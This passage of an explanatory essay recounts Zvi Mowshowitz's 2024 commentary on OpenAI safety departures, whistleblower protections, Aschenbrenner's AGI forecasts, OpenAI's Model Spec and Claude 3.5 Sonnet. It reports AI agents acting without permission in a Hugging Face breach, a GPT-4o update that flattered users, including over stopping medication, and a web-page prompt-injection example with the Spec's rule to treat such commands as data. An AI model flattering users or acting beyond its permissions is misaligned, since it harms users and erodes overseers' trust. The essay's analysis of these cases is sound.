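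He also asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Advanced to name the ten most important people, past or present, in OpenAI's work on AGI safety. On average, more than 70% of those named had left, including the top five on every list. Mowshowitz concluded that this was no coincidence, but it is weak evidence. Because past employees count, such a list includes more leavers every year. The chatbots also tended to name famous people, several of whom were famous partly because they had left to start Anthropic. Some of those named were known mainly for other work, such as Alec Radford, who led the research behind the first GPT models.

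Mowshowitz named five people from the lists who were still at OpenAI: Altman, Schulman, Radford, Miles Brundage and Jeff Wu. All but Altman left before the end of 2024. Schulman went to Anthropic in August to concentrate on alignment, though he said OpenAI had supported such work. Brundage left in October because he wanted more freedom to publish, and OpenAI disbanded his team, which had advised on preparing for AGI. The departures continued as Mowshowitz expected, but not everyone left in protest. Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) in August that by his own count nearly half the staff who had worked on long-term risks were gone.

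### Those who were not alarmed

A Twitter user called Mason argued that people who thought their company was about to destroy humanity would break their contracts, not resign with cryptic posts. Mowshowitz agreed that if the leavers had known of a specific, imminent catastrophe, they would probably have spoken, so their caution was some evidence against one. But he feared that OpenAI would handle AGI badly at some unknown later date, and people who think that is likely have no obvious moment at which to ruin themselves. He also complained that critics call worried people insincere if they make no extreme sacrifice and foolish if they do.

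Colin Fraser, who regarded superintelligence as science fiction, thought OpenAI could not afford basic research into it. Mowshowitz replied that the company could raise as much money as it wanted, and that Leike was complaining that it paid too little attention to controlling the next generation of models, which any business would need to do. He thought a clash of cultures was a better explanation. Fraser had a point about scarcity, since chips are not immediately available even to a company with money, but OpenAI had promised Leike's team a share of the chips it already had.

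Another critic, Gallabytes, was glad that the resources were going elsewhere because he thought the research approach was wrong. The team had studied "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one in the hope that the stronger model learns what the weaker one meant instead of copying its mistakes. Mowshowitz agreed that this would fail for AI far beyond human ability, but he expected it to be useful for GPT-5 and saw no sign that OpenAI was moving the resources to a better safety plan.

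Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the urgency was mistaken. He wrote that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat, and compared Leike to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling jet airliners. Mowshowitz answered with a joke about people who think Claude Opus is dumber than a cat. LeCun deserved a proper reply, because his argument was about timing and would have justified OpenAI's priorities if he had been right. Later events have counted against him, since by 2026 OpenAI was dealing with AI agents that acted without permission, including in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face.

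### Later warnings and whistleblower law

The letter that Saunders signed, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 4 June 2024. Kokotajlo helped organise it, and current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, to let staff raise such concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and to support open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Mowshowitz covered the letter in *OpenAI #8*.

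Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the specific charges thin. Kokotajlo had offered only one, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that other agreements still stopped the signatories from saying more. OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty of confidentiality, so former staff could say they were worried but not exactly why. A *New Yorker* article that Mowshowitz quotes later supported Kokotajlo's charge, reporting that Microsoft had released an early version in India without completing a required safety review and that Altman had not told the board.

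In *Exodus*, Mowshowitz cited the exit contracts as a reason to support the whistleblower protections then in SB 1047, a California bill, whatever one thought of the rest of it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but a narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone at the company who can act on it. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for them. The law does not protect people who go to journalists, so it would not have covered what Kokotajlo did.

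Disputes over safety staff have continued at OpenAI. In September 2024 the company created a small team to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* later reported that OpenAI had moved all seven members elsewhere. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026), the case involved their work with an outside group that evaluates AI, and all three had recently posted about AI safety. ABC News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that they accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests first. As with the two dismissals in April 2024, outsiders know too little about the information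 to tell whether the stated reason was the real one.

Two days later David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also criticised the company's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, which he argued guarantees occasional failures that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson had joined about three and a half years earlier, when former employees could have lost all their equity for publishing an essay like his.

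## June 2024: Aschenbrenner's forecasts, the Model Spec and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In early June Leopold Aschenbrenner, the 22-year-old whom OpenAI had fired from the Superalignment team in April, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting AGI by about 2027. He discussed it for four and a half hours in Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Mowshowitz went through the interview in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) and responded to the essays in *The Leopold Model* (2024). He thought Aschenbrenner was "dangerously wrong" about alignment, but thanked him for explaining his beliefs in such detail.

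### Why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner told Patel that the trouble began with a memo in which he warned that OpenAI was not protecting its model weights and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. He sent it to the board after a major security incident. The personnel department gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Later the company questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company", as Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also reported.

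Officially, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for a leak. Six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028, which he said was already the Superalignment team's public timetable. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than just warning him because of the security memo.

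OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner the equity he was about to earn, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. Unlike Kokotajlo, he did not yet own the equity, so this time OpenAI was at least offering something in return for silence.

In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz reminded readers that Aschenbrenner's account was one side of the story. He thought that if it was true and complete, the leak was a pretext for firing Aschenbrenner. He put a lot of weight on the fact that OpenAI had denied nothing for more than a week. OpenAI disputed the account in July, when a spokeswoman told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure. The two accounts conflict on why he left, and only OpenAI's records could settle the question.

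### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner makes his forecast by adding up growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power that goes into training with the savings from better algorithms. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of *Situational Awareness*, he puts each at about half an order of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so over four years effective compute grows by

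10^((0.5 + 0.5) × 4) = 10^4 = 10,000.

His own best guess for the four years to the end of 2027 is ten times higher, about 100,000, with a range from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The extra factor of ten has to come from computing power, since he expects algorithms to contribute a factor of only about 100. That would take a data centre costing more than $100 billion, which he considered plausible but less certain than a smaller one. Some of his more striking claims depend on the higher guess. For example, he writes that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could train it in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so at the steady rates it would take about 13 minutes.

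A jump of roughly this size separated GPT-2, released in 2019, from GPT-4. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected another such jump to produce models that can do the work of an AI researcher, which is what he means by AGI. He also expected large gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as giving a model tools, memory and time to think before it answers. He told Patel that a shortage of training text was the most likely reason for progress to stall.

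The weak step in Aschenbrenner's forecast is matching levels of computing power to school ages. Yudkowsky objected to the labels on the graph because nobody knows how far up the graph human-level research lies. Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch, accepted the trend but argued that GPT-4 has far more stored knowledge than a high-school student and less flexible intelligence than a preschooler. Mowshowitz agreed that the comparison was poor but thought it might still give roughly the right answer.

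In *The Leopold Model* he went through about forty of Aschenbrenner's claims and put odds on most of them. These are the ones that matter most to the argument:

| Claim | Mowshowitz's odds |
|---|---|
| Computing power and models' prediction accuracy stay on trend until physical limits | 85% |
| If so, abilities grow roughly as Aschenbrenner expects | about 50% |
| An AI that can do AI research transforms the world within a few years | 90% |
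| The labs' security is far too weak to stop a foreign state | 95% |
| Alignment is an ordinary engineering problem | 20% |
| Written constraints are enough to control a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability | 5% |
| A lead of several years, used well, is enough to solve alignment | 40% |
| No good deal with China is possible | 60% |

Multiplying the first two rows (0.85 × 0.5) gives a chance of about 43% that Aschenbrenner's picture of the technology is right, without a strict deadline. A prediction market that Mowshowitz ran put the chance of an AI able to replace a remote worker by the end of 2027 at 33%. He warned that he held all these numbers loosely and that readers would find inconsistencies among them.

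Aschenbrenner was also starting an investment fund to bet on fast AGI, so he stood to gain if people believed him. One critic doubted his honesty. Mowshowitz thought the central forecast was sincere, though he found the passages on patriotism and the Constitution rather overdone.

### The race with China

Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take control of the leading labs in a national effort he called The Project, with the companies in a role like Boeing's. After Mowshowitz showed him a draft, Aschenbrenner told him that he did not want a race at any cost. He thought a close race would almost certainly end badly. He wanted America to lock down its labs, build a long lead over China, and spend part of that lead on safety.

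Mowshowitz replied that extra time at the end helps only if alignment is moderately hard. If it is easy, nobody needs the lead. If researchers get only one try at a very hard problem, handing it to automated researchers in the last few months will fail. The lab would also have to know when it was about to build the first truly dangerous model, and nobody knows how to tell. Even if alignment worked, he expected competition to push people into handing one decision after another to their AIs. Aschenbrenner hardly discussed this. He told Patel that the AIs would follow the Constitution, as soldiers do when they refuse unlawful orders.

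The two men also disagreed about diplomacy. Aschenbrenner thought either side could break a treaty too easily for it to last, so America should negotiate only once it was clearly winning. Mowshowitz pointed out that large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could check them. He also thought China would find it humiliating to be offered a deal once America was clearly winning. He considered it crazy not to try hard for an agreement if one believed anything like Aschenbrenner's forecast. He worried that the essays would prompt China to steal America's secrets quickly and prepare to race.

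Aschenbrenner even wanted to keep alignment research secret from China. Mowshowitz answered that, on Aschenbrenner's own theory, China could catch up only by stealing secrets. If it stole them, the secrecy would have failed, and if it didn't, it would lose anyway. This argument leaves out the possibility that spies might get a model without the alignment research, but in that case everyone would be better off if China had the research too.

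Mowshowitz found Aschenbrenner's least dramatic proposals the most convincing. He accepted the case for better security, whatever happens with AGI, and for building power plants and data centres in America.

### The forecast a year before its deadline

Trusting the trend has served Aschenbrenner well so far. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting events, were among those who missed by the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed that by July.

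Evidence has also emerged of the feedback loop that Aschenbrenner predicted, in which AI speeds up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't verify much of this.

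Replacing a researcher is harder than helping one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. AGI by Aschenbrenner's definition has not arrived, and his forecast has a year left. The 33% on Mowshowitz's market now looks low.

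The Project has not happened either. Mowshowitz had put the chance of some form of soft nationalisation at about 70% if the timelines were right, and doubted that governments would realise what was happening in time. Government intervention has instead been more piecemeal. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

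### OpenAI's first Model Spec

Aschenbrenner hoped that AIs would obey a constitution. In May 2024 OpenAI, his former employer, published something similar but more modest, the first Model Spec, which Mowshowitz reviewed in June. Its three broad objectives were to help developers and users, benefit humanity, and reflect well on OpenAI. It also had six rules, on subjects such as privacy and dangerous information, and ten defaults, such as asking clarifying questions. The model had to follow the rules whatever the user asked, but a developer or user could override the defaults.

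OpenAI also ranked the sources of instructions. Its own (the "platform") come first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's, then tool output, such as a web page the model has opened. If a page contains an instruction for AI models to add a certain link to their answers, the model should treat it as information about the page and not obey it, because whoever wrote it may be malicious. Mowshowitz approved of the ranking but took this example to mean that the model should withhold links. A reader who replied as if he had helped write the Spec explained that links were fine and the point was to ignore commands from web pages.

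Mowshowitz's main complaint was that OpenAI had put many items in the wrong category. One rule told the model not to produce erotica, extreme gore, slurs or "unsolicited profanity", which he called "a good default" and "a bad rule". The word "unsolicited" already makes the ban on profanity a default, since users can ask the model to swear. He wanted the same for gore and erotica, perhaps with a check on the user's age. He would have kept the ban on slurs to protect OpenAI's reputation.

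Mowshowitz questioned whether other items listed as defaults were really rules. OpenAI listed neutrality on controversial subjects as a default, but in its examples the model stayed neutral even when a user plainly wanted an opinion. In another example, a user asks how to starve without other people noticing, and the model gently refuses. Mowshowitz asked whether the user could insist, and wrote that if not, OpenAI should call it a rule.

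He then drafted his own version. One of its defaults, "Do Not Be a Sycophant", was that the model should not adapt to a user's views unless asked, even if adapting would earn better ratings. He also proposed banning two harmless words, "shibboleth" and "bamboozle", so that anyone who tricked a model into saying them could prove, without publishing anything harmful, that its safeguards had failed. The reader who replied liked that idea a lot.

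Mowshowitz wanted the model, by default, to follow an expert script when someone talks of suicide, but to drop the script if the user asked. He kept a separate rule against helping with self-harm, but people in a crisis are badly placed to decide which safeguards they need. His default looks worse since October 2026, when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press) reported allegations that ChatGPT had assisted or failed to discourage suicide.

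Mowshowitz wrote that a specification "will not help you align an AGI" and that none of his changes could fix that. The reader replied that even an AGI should have a written specification, perhaps one about how to reason towards the right answer, and asked what the alternative was. The reader was right that a company needs to decide what it wants from a model and write it down, but Mowshowitz was making a different point, that writing it down does not make the model comply.

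### The rewrite and the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI rewrote the Spec in February 2025 and gave each instruction a level of authority, showing who may override it. This dealt with much of Mowshowitz's complaint about rules and defaults. The new version also allowed erotica and gore in some creative contexts, and told models not to flatter users or always agree with them. Mowshowitz reviewed it that month and thought it was an improvement, but he complained that most of its examples had obvious answers, when harder ones would have shown where OpenAI drew the line.

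Two months later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI broke its own instruction about flattery with an update to GPT-4o. The model began to praise almost anything, including foolish business plans and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days.

OpenAI's explanation closely matched the danger Mowshowitz had named in his proposed default. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Some testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update after trials with users looked good. It had no specific test for sycophancy before launch.

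The failure also supports Mowshowitz's wider point about specifications. OpenAI had written the right instruction, but its training process rewarded something else. Still, the Spec was useful because it let people say that GPT-4o was faulty by OpenAI's own standard. Mowshowitz had given this as one of the reasons for publishing such a document.

In revisions to the Model Spec in 2025, OpenAI added a top "root" level for instructions that even its own system messages cannot override, along with protections for users under 18. In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT, much as Mowshowitz had suggested, but OpenAI then postponed the change.

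### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. It cost developers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of Claude 3 Opus, and ran twice as fast. The same day, Willison called it "likely now the single best available LLM" in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Mowshowitz agreed four days later in *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). He had already preferred Opus to GPT-4o for his own work, but now thought the choice was no longer close.

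Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) quotes the company's announcement, which claimed new records in graduate-level reasoning, general knowledge and coding. In Anthropic's own test of fixing code, the new model solved 64% of the problems and Opus solved 38%. Specialists who compared the two preferred the new model, by as much as 82% to 18% in law. Mowshowitz said he trusted Anthropic not to game its benchmarks. He had put less trust in Meta's own tests in April.

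Mowshowitz hadn't yet tried Artifacts, a new window that shows the code or documents Claude produces, so he again relied on users' reports. One user found the model decent at designing cargo airships, which other models had done badly. Leike, who had by then joined Anthropic, used it to explain research papers and often didn't check the answers. Fraser found that it still failed puzzles a six-year-old could solve. Mowshowitz replied that people pick those puzzles because language models fail them, and that Anthropic deserved credit for not training on them to avoid embarrassment.

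Mowshowitz also expected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to take first place in Chatbot Arena, probably by a decent margin, but it did not. A commenter under *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported scores of 1287 for GPT-4o and 1271 for Claude, which means GPT-4o would win about 52% of their contests. Another suggested that short, casual prompts don't show Claude's strengths in long conversations and coding. That may be right, but Mowshowitz already knew about these limits when he made the prediction.

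Alex Albert, an Anthropic employee, wrote that AI would write a large share of all code within a year. Some people saw this as the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, while Dean Ball, a policy writer, saw it as people using good tools. Mowshowitz said it was not self-improvement yet, "but that is how it begins". METR's estimate of late 2026 suggests that he was right to take the early signs seriously.

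### The promise about the frontier

The release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet revived an argument about whether Anthropic had promised not to push AI forward. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic, had understood from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to the LessWrong post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The writer Gwern had the same impression, and others said Amodei had told several people something similar.

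Anthropic's employees answered that the company had never promised this. They said it had taken the effect on the frontier into account, and had held back the first Claude for that reason. A commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* had asked Anthropic directly whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had already been noticeably ahead.

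Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had said it would try to avoid advancing the frontier, but had made no firm promise. He advised readers to pay close attention to that difference, because the company had shown itself willing to give an impression of its plans and then act otherwise. His judgment is fair, and perhaps a little generous to Anthropic, since an investor and several other people came away with the same wrong idea, probably because of what the company told them.

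Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for not training its models on users' conversations without explicit permission, although a commenter pointed out an exception for conversations flagged by its safety systems. In August 2025 the company changed its consumer policy and began training on users' chats unless they opted out.

Mowshowitz found it implausible that Anthropic's releases did nothing to speed up its rivals, but plausible that the effect was small if OpenAI and Google were already going as fast as they could.

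By late 2026 Anthropic had caught up with its rivals. Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on a combined index of benchmarks, though OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. Meanwhile, Amodei (November 2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Such a law would favour the leading companies if it were badly written, but it would also bind Anthropic, unlike the understanding with Moskovitz.
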